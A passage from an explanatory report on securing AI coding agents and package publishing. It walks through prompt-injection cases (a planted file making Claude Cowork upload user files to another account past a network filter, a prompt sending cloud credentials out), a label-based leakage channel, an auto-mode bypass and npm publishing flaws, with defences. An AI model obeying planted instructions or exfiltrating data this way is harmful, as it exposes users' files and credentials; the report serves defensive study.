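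Cathedral may have both broken the rules and found a serious problem. Alex Stamos, chief information security officer at the AI company Cognition, reviewed Cathedral's draft at the Post's invitation. He considered the findings significant and thought Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better, according to 凤凰网. Anthropic closed the access routes and turned off the affected software until the suppliers confirmed a fix. Cathedral sells AI security tools to companies and the US government, so it had a commercial reason to make the findings sound alarming, while Anthropic had a reason to play them down.

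Other researchers have avoided the problem by choosing safer targets. Aikido, for example, tested its attack on a private copy of Google's repository. The test proved that the attack worked, exposed no one's data and required no permission to enter Google's systems.

### When to publish before a fix

Publishing a flaw early informs users and attackers at the same time, so it makes sense only if users gain more than attackers do. The clearest case is a flaw that attackers are already using, because keeping it secret protects only the people who haven't been attacked yet, and only until attackers reach them. Project Zero cuts its disclosure deadline to seven days in such cases.

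If there is no sign of an attack, the maker should have a fair chance to respond before a researcher publishes the flaw. Khan gave Cline 39 days. Mindgard gave Cursor seven months to stop running a project's own copy of Git. A maker that is working on a fix and explaining the delay deserves more time than one that doesn't answer, especially if the fix has to work across many products.

Whether to publish early also depends on what users can do without the maker. Developers who read about the flaw Mindgard reported could open unfamiliar projects in an isolated environment, and a maintainer who learns of a dangerous workflow setting can remove it in minutes. If only the maker can act, as with a flaw on its own servers, early publication helps users mainly by putting pressure on the maker. That is a weaker reason to publish, so publication should normally wait until private pressure has failed.

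Researchers can also publish in stages. Since 2025, Project Zero has publicly named the affected product within about a week of reporting a flaw, and kept the technical details for later. Staging works less well for prompt injection. Anyone who knows that an agent reads issues filed by strangers can try their own wording, so withholding the exact text gives little protection, while naming the setting or permission to remove helps users a great deal. A patch may never stop the model from obeying strangers, so a researcher who waited for a complete fix might never publish. It is better to publish once the maker has limited what the agent can do, or has had a reasonable time to do so.

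## Fixing the flaws: limits on agents, publishing and installation

No update can guarantee that a model will never follow instructions from an untrusted source, so most of the useful fixes work outside the model. They limit what an agent can access, who can publish a release and how quickly users install it. Each fix stops only some attacks, and most slow down someone's work.

### Keeping strangers' text away from secrets

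The programmer Simon Willison coined the term "lethal trifecta" for three abilities that together let an attacker steal data through an agent: reading untrusted text, accessing private data and sending information out. If the agent lacks any one of them, the theft fails. But an agent without access to private data can still do harm, for example by installing a malicious package or altering a project's code.

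Meta's Rule of Two covers such changes as well as theft. As Samsen Knowledge's *Agents Rule of Two* summarises it, an agent should have at most two of these abilities:

- It processes untrusted input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It changes things or communicates with the outside world.

If a task needs all three abilities, a person has to approve what the agent does. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) gives the example of an email assistant that reads strangers' messages, searches its owner's inbox and sends replies. Under the rule, its owner would approve each reply. Microsoft recommends the same rule for AI agents in build pipelines.

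The rule is easy to misapply because separate jobs can affect one another. Cline's triage agent couldn't read the publish tokens but could write to a cache that the nightly job loaded. In Elad Meged's attack on Codex, one run wrote the rules file that the next run trusted. A maintainer therefore has to consider every file that a later job will load. Two abilities can also be enough for a serious attack. An agent that reads strangers' pull requests and can merge them can put malicious code into a release without any secrets.

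### Narrow tools and isolated machines

Many workflows give an agent a shell when it only needs a tool for a specific task, such as adding a label. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) similarly says that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions it is authorised to take. Microsoft advises giving each workflow its own key with the fewest possible permissions, and watching for unusual use. Separate keys are more work to manage, but if one is stolen, they make it much easier to work out what the thief could have reached.

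Isolation limits the damage when an agent goes wrong. Anthropic argues that a sandbox has to restrict both file and network access. A hijacked agent could send out the user's SSH keys if the network were open, or use unrestricted file access to escape the sandbox and reach the network. Claude Code's sandbox also saves users time, which is rare for a security measure. It reduced permission prompts by 84%, according to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*.

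However, that sandbox covers only shell commands. Anthropic says Claude Code's file tools, MCP servers and hooks still run directly on the user's machine unless the user puts the whole assistant in a container or virtual machine. But full isolation caused problems for Anthropic's office assistant, Claude Cowork. When it ran entirely inside a virtual machine, any failure at startup made the product unusable, and companies complained that their security software couldn't monitor what happened inside. Anthropic later moved the agent's control program and local MCP servers out of the virtual machine, but the code that Claude runs stayed inside.

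Network limits can let data out even when they work as designed. Claude Cowork needed access to Anthropic's service. A researcher planted a file containing hidden instructions and the key to a different Anthropic account, and Claude uploaded the user's files to that account. The network filter allowed the upload because it checked only the destination, which was on its approved list. Anthropic now treats approving a site as permission to do everything that site allows, and its filter rejects requests that don't carry the session's own token. Claude Code's blanket approval of Hugging Face was the same kind of mistake.

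Isolation is particularly valuable when the user has been deceived. In an internal test in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher got an employee to paste a malicious prompt into Claude Code that included a step to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside server. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 runs. A model has little basis for rejecting an instruction from its own user, but a network filter would have blocked the transfer regardless of who requested it.

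### What human approval adds

People are poor at reviewing a long series of commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those commands are probably harmless, so Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, replacing one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

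Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode, in which a classifier reviews each action. Auto mode blocked 937 of them, or 89%. The testers caught only six that auto mode had allowed, so using both would have raised the total to 943. The gap between auto mode and the testers is so large that the conclusion probably holds despite two limitations. The testers were working on someone else's project in a test environment and might have taken more care with their own files, and Anthropic had a product to promote.

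Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude proposes before starting work, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Many of those rejections must be about the quality of the plan, but the difference suggests that people pay more attention to a few large decisions than to many small ones. A team should therefore save human approval for steps such as merging code or publishing a release. The reviewer also has to look at the code itself, since an agent that has read forged data may describe a malicious change as safe.

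### Redesigning an agent that sorts issues

Cline's triage agent shows how much these limits can achieve. It read strangers' issues with a shell, file and web tools, a GitHub token and access to a shared cache. A safer version would split the work into two jobs:

1. A new issue starts the first job on a fresh runner. The job removes hidden comments, then gives the model the issue's text and the titles of other open issues. The model has no tools, and the job's GitHub token can only read issues.
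2. The model answers with one label from a fixed list of eight and, if it sees a likely duplicate, that issue's number.
3. The second job runs an ordinary script on another machine, without a model. The script rejects any answer that isn't on the list or isn't the number of a real issue.
4. The script adds the label to the issue that started the workflow. It may add a "possible duplicate" label too, but it never closes an issue.
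5. A maintainer writes any reply.

The program that calls the model still needs a key for the AI service, but a model without tools can't read it. The key should belong to this workflow alone and have a spending limit. Neither job uses the build cache or publishes the model's full answer.

If an injection succeeds completely, the attacker can mislabel their own issue and waste a little of the project's AI budget. They could also write an issue title that leads the model to mark someone else's report as a possible duplicate, which is why the script mustn't close anything.

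Even a model that can only answer with one of eight labels can leak secrets. Each label carries three bits, so an attacker who could get a 40-character random token into the prompt could extract it with about 80 issues. Developers therefore have to prevent the model from accessing secrets as well as restrict its answers.

However, this agent can't answer users' questions or investigate bugs in the code, which Cline's agent was supposed to do. A project that wants those features could start a more capable agent after a maintainer has read the issue. It should give that agent the exact text the maintainer read, because the issue's author could edit it afterwards.

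### How well current models resist injection

Anthropic's models now resist most single attempts at prompt injection. Anthropic reports that, on a test by the security company Gray Swan, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt, but 5–6% of the time when the attacker could make 100 attempts and adapt to the results. An attacker who can open as many GitHub issues as they like can also try repeatedly and adapt.

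In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for Claude Code's individual and team subscribers. It had commissioned an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to test 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. Without auto mode, an average of 0.09% succeeded, so the models themselves resisted nearly all the attacks in this test. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 5.83% of the time with Codex's automatic review and 19.03% of the time with full access. The test left out both companies' browser safeguards, and OpenAI had released a new version of its automatic review by the time Anthropic published the results.

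Zero successes in a test don't prove that the true rate is zero. With n independent attempts and no successes, the highest rate that fits the result at 95% confidence is:

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 720 independent attempts, this gives a limit of about 0.4%. But the test ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and repeats of the same scenario are not independent. If only the 72 scenarios count as independent, the limit rises to about 4%. Either limit applies only to attacks like those in the test.

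Later that month, Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who publishes as wunderwuzzi (2026), tried a different attack, described in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*. He asked Claude Code to summarise a website and got it to run an attacker's code in 60–80% of attempts.

The two results are compatible because the tests measured different things. Trajectory Labs used many scenarios tuned against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, so its results show how current models handle attacks they haven't faced before. Rehberger built one attack specifically for Opus 5 in auto mode and ran it a few times. The result is strong evidence that a determined attacker can defeat Claude, but Rehberger's success rate is a poor estimate of how often an ordinary website would.

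Willison (2026) accepts a reader's point that Rehberger's attack isn't a classic prompt injection, because Claude never followed an instruction from the website. The site created a situation in which reasonable-looking steps ended with Claude running malicious code. A filter that looks for planted instructions would have found nothing. In a few runs, Claude noticed the malware and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked the command.

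Anthropic told Rehberger that auto mode was working as designed, according to *Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page* (Constantin, 2026). Anthropic also said that auto mode is a convenience backed by a best-effort classifier, and that the real protection is operating-system isolation with control over network access, according to Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*. This is a sensible account of what a classifier can do, and Anthropic had said in its announcement that auto mode doesn't eliminate risk. But Anthropic made the classifier the default and left users to set up full isolation, so many will have only the weaker protection.

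Choi and colleagues found another gap in defences against injected instructions, most of which don't reliably stop forged data. Developers can reasonably choose a model for its low rate of successful injections, but that rate is a poor reason to give the model a publish token.

### Publishing without stored tokens

Trusted publishing removes the long-lived token that thieves used against Cline and LiteLLM. A maintainer tells the registry which repository and workflow may publish a package. When that workflow runs, the build service gives it a signed statement of its identity. The registry checks the statement and returns a credential that expires within minutes. npm has offered trusted publishing since July 2025 and automatically attaches a provenance record, which is a signed statement of where and how the package was built.

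The attackers who compromised LiteLLM got a PyPI token because a security scanner ran in the same environment as the publishing job. Dholakia and Jaff now plan to use trusted publishing, which replaces stored tokens with short-lived credentials, and to run tests, security scans and releases in separate environments. Both changes are necessary, because malware in the publishing job could still request its own short-lived credential.

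Only about half of the 27 most-downloaded npm packages use trusted publishing, according to Commit's *Half of npm’s Top Packages Don’t Use Trusted Publishing*. Setting it up used to be tedious for projects with dozens of packages, but maintainers have been able to configure many at once since February 2026, according to GitHub's *npm bulk trusted publishing config and script security now generally available* (2026).

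Attackers have already published malware through the trusted route. In May 2026, an attacker compromised TanStack, a family of popular web development packages. SLSA (2026), the project behind a widely used provenance standard, describes an attack much like the one on Cline. A stranger's pull request ran code in the main repository and poisoned the build cache. The release job loaded the poisoned files, and the attacker's code took the job's identity token from memory and published directly to npm.

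A month later, someone used a compromised maintainer account to publish more than 30 Red Hat packages containing a worm. Boost Security's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* explains that the attacker put a fake release workflow on temporary branches, where the main branch's protections did not apply. The packages had valid provenance, as did a package in a campaign that Mascellino (2026) describes in *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign*.

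These provenance records accurately showed that the project's own pipeline had published the package, but they did not show that its maintainers had approved it. This kind of attack will mislead a user who treats a valid record as proof of safety.

npm lets a project tie publishing to a GitHub "environment", which can restrict releases to chosen branches and require someone's approval. Many projects leave this optional field blank, although filling it in takes about five minutes per package, according to Arrange Act Assert's *The trusted publishing setting that would have blocked the npm snapshot-branch attacks*. npm also offers staged publishing, which holds a new version until a maintainer approves it with a second login step, so an attacker has to compromise both the pipeline and a maintainer. The drawback is that every release has to wait until a maintainer is available.

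GitHub has also changed some defaults. Its standard component for copying a repository no longer fetches code from strangers' forks in the situations attackers most often exploit, unless the project opts out. InfoQ's *GitHub Hardens npm and Actions Defaults, Drawing Debate over Delays versus Signing* (2026) points out that only the moderate changes are automatic, and projects have to choose the strongest protections themselves.

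### Old accounts and signatures

Trusted publishing gives little protection if an old token or account can still publish, as happened at Mastra. A project should remove publishing rights from people who no longer use them and tell the registry to refuse stored tokens. But the project should keep at least two active maintainers, or one lost password could prevent an urgent fix.

Attackers also target active maintainers. Adventures in Nodeland, a newsletter by a maintainer of Node.js software, describes a campaign in which strangers asked maintainers of very popular packages to install fake "review software". npm now makes high-impact accounts read-only for 72 hours after someone changes the email address or uses a recovery code, which gives the real owner time to notice. Critics quoted by InfoQ reply that maintainers go on holiday for longer than that. One critic reports buying the expired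 email domain of a package's only author for eight dollars, and says a 72-hour wait wouldn't have mattered.

The same critics want maintainers to sign releases with keys that the registry never holds. Signatures could have exposed the malicious versions of LiteLLM, as long as the signing key wasn't stored in the build pipeline with the credentials the attackers stole. Dholakia and Jaff have begun work on signing. Others object that a compromised pipeline will sign whatever it builds, which is true if the key is in the pipeline, as it would have been in an attack like the one on TanStack. Signing helps against theft of a registry token, but only if maintainers sign their releases and users check the signatures.

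### The npm naming flaw

In October 2026, the security company Bloom Security disclosed a flaw in trusted publishing itself. *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (Zorz, 2026) explains that npm recorded a trusted repository by its name. GitHub also gives each repository a permanent number, which stays the same if the owner renames the repository. GitHub includes this number in the signed statement, but npm didn't check it.

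If a maintainer renamed, moved or deleted the repository, its old name could become available. An attacker could then register the name, add a workflow file with the expected filename and get permission to publish the package without stealing anything. Abandoned account names on Hugging Face created much the same weakness for AI models.

Bloom found more than 1,500 exposed packages, which together had over a million downloads a month, an average of roughly 700 each. It tested the whole attack on its own packages. A hijacked release would have carried a valid provenance record naming the attacker's repository. Because that repository had taken over the maintainer's old name, the record could have looked right to someone who compared names.

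The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026) notes that the flaw affected projects using trusted publishing only if the trusted repository had never published a version of the package, because npm began to use the permanent number after the first successful release. GitHub also retires the names of some popular repositories, and Bloom says it excluded those from its count.

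Bloom reported the flaw on 6 June, and GitHub announced a fix on 2 October, 118 days later. A new trusted publishing configuration now expires after 48 hours unless the project uses it to publish. npm has also stopped accepting identity tokens from workflows that start when someone comments on an issue, which removes one way for a stranger's text to lead to a release. GitHub hasn't said whether the fix also protects configurations that published before the change, and nobody knows whether an attacker used the flaw.

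### Installing exact versions, later

Bloom also found that AI agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical company machine and close to 350 on a developer's, not counting those packages' dependencies (Adebayo, 2026, *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers*). Bloom sells protection for such machines, so it has an interest in high figures, but even a much lower number would be more than most people could check by hand. Automatic limits are therefore more realistic than asking developers to be careful.

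Pinning tells the installer to use one exact version of each package. It works best with a lock file, which lists every package in the project, including indirect dependencies, with a fingerprint of each package's contents. Pinning protected LiteLLM's own container image. But someone has to keep updating the pins to get security fixes, and an update can bring in malware.

A waiting period makes installation safer by keeping out releases that are only a few days old. Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing updates, now waits three days before suggesting a new version, but this doesn't affect an agent that installs a package directly. In 2026, npm and Python's installer, pip, gained settings that make them ignore very recent releases, but users have to turn these on.

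npm version 12 made the largest change by turning off install scripts, and it also blocks dependencies fetched directly from Git or a web address. Those could run code even with install scripts disabled, because a Git dependency could include a settings file that told npm which program to use as Git, as GitHub explains. Some honest packages need install scripts, so the new default breaks certain builds. An agent asked to repair such a build may simply turn the scripts back on.

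The table shows how these measures would work against three attacks, assuming that the user had a pin from before the attack and that the installer applied the waiting period.

| Attack | How long the malicious copy was available | Three-day wait | Exact pin | Install scripts off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cline's command-line program | About 8 hours | Stops it | Stops it | Stops it |
| LiteLLM | 40 minutes to about 3 hours, depending on the account | Stops it | Stops it | No effect, because the malware ran when Python or the program started |
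| Claude Code extension in Cursor's marketplace | About 11 hours | Unreliable, because the attacker altered files under a genuine version number | Works only if the editor also checks a fingerprint | No effect |

A three-day wait is more than six times as long as the longest of these windows. The attack on Mastra shows why the wait has to apply to each version. The attacker first published a clean version of easy-day-js, and could have left it online for weeks before releasing the malicious update. A wait counted only from the package's first release would then have allowed the update to be installed immediately.

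According to InfoQ, defenders of delaying the installation of new releases argue that it gives scanners time to work and doesn't depend on recognising each new way of disguising malware. One objection is that waiting only postpones the danger, because nobody will discover an attack if everybody waits. This is partly right, since a crash on a victim's machine exposed the LiteLLM malware. But security companies such as StepSecurity also scan new releases without relying on victims.

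Waiting to install new releases doesn't stop malware that goes unnoticed for longer than the delay. The North Korean PromptMink campaign published packages for seven months. Waiting also delays urgent security fixes, so a team needs a way to make exceptions, preferably one that an agent can't use by itself.

### Cleaning up after an attack

Updating or uninstalling a malicious package doesn't undo what it did. The order of the clean-up matters, because malware that is still running can steal the replacement credentials too:

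1. Disconnect the affected machine and stop automatic releases.
2. From a clean computer, revoke every credential the malware could have reached.
3. Try each old credential to confirm that it no longer works.
4. Remove anything that would let the attacker back in, or rebuild the machine.
5. Check everything that the stolen credentials could have published or changed.

Replacing every credential an attacker could have reached is safer than looking for proof of theft. Anthropic warns that when a poisoned tool result leads an agent to leak data, the log shows only a successful, authorised request. GitHub now offers tools that let users revoke exposed credentials themselves, according to a summary of its post *Disrupting supply chain attacks on npm and GitHub Actions*. Checking that the old credentials no longer work takes minutes, and would have caught Cline's mistake of deleting the wrong npm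 token.

The search for what the attacker left behind has to include the AI assistant's hooks, MCP servers, rules files and saved memory, as well as the machine's background services and SSH keys. An instruction planted in the assistant's memory or rules file loads again each time the assistant starts. The search also has to cover the repository's workflow files, caches, branches and installed apps. Dholakia and Jaff report that LiteLLM removed about 6,000 open branches and replaced its maintainers' accounts as well as its keys.

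The maintainers then have to compare their releases with the source code, including releases on marketplaces the attacker does not seem to have touched. LiteLLM had outside researchers review its check and paused new releases during the investigation. A missing provenance record is a useful warning, but after attacks like those on TanStack and Red Hat, maintainers also have to check that each release came from a branch and a change they recognise. If they find a malicious version, they need to warn its users, who must repeat the same steps on their own machines.

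### Measures compared by route of entry

In this table, "strong" means that a measure would probably have stopped most of the known attacks by that route if set up properly. "Partial" means that it stops some of them or limits the damage. The ratings are judgements based on the incidents and experiments, since nobody has tested all the measures side by side.

| Measure | Public text | Stolen credentials | Project files | Connectors and skills | Package choice | Model files |
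|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep untrusted text, secrets and outward channels apart | Strong | Little | Partial | Partial | Partial | Little |
| Isolate the whole assistant and limit its network | Partial | Partial | Strong | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Require approval for a few important steps | Partial | Little | Partial | Partial | Partial | Little |
| Use a more resistant model | Partial | Little | Partial | Partial | Partial | Little |
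| Trusted publishing with branch limits and staged approval | Partial | Strong | Little | Partial | Little | Little |
| Exact versions with fingerprints | Little | Strong | Little | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Waiting period for each new version | Little | Strong | Little | Partial | Partial | Little |
| Install scripts off | Partial | Partial | Little | Partial | Partial | Little |
| Model formats that store only weights | Little | Little | Little | Little | Little | Partial |
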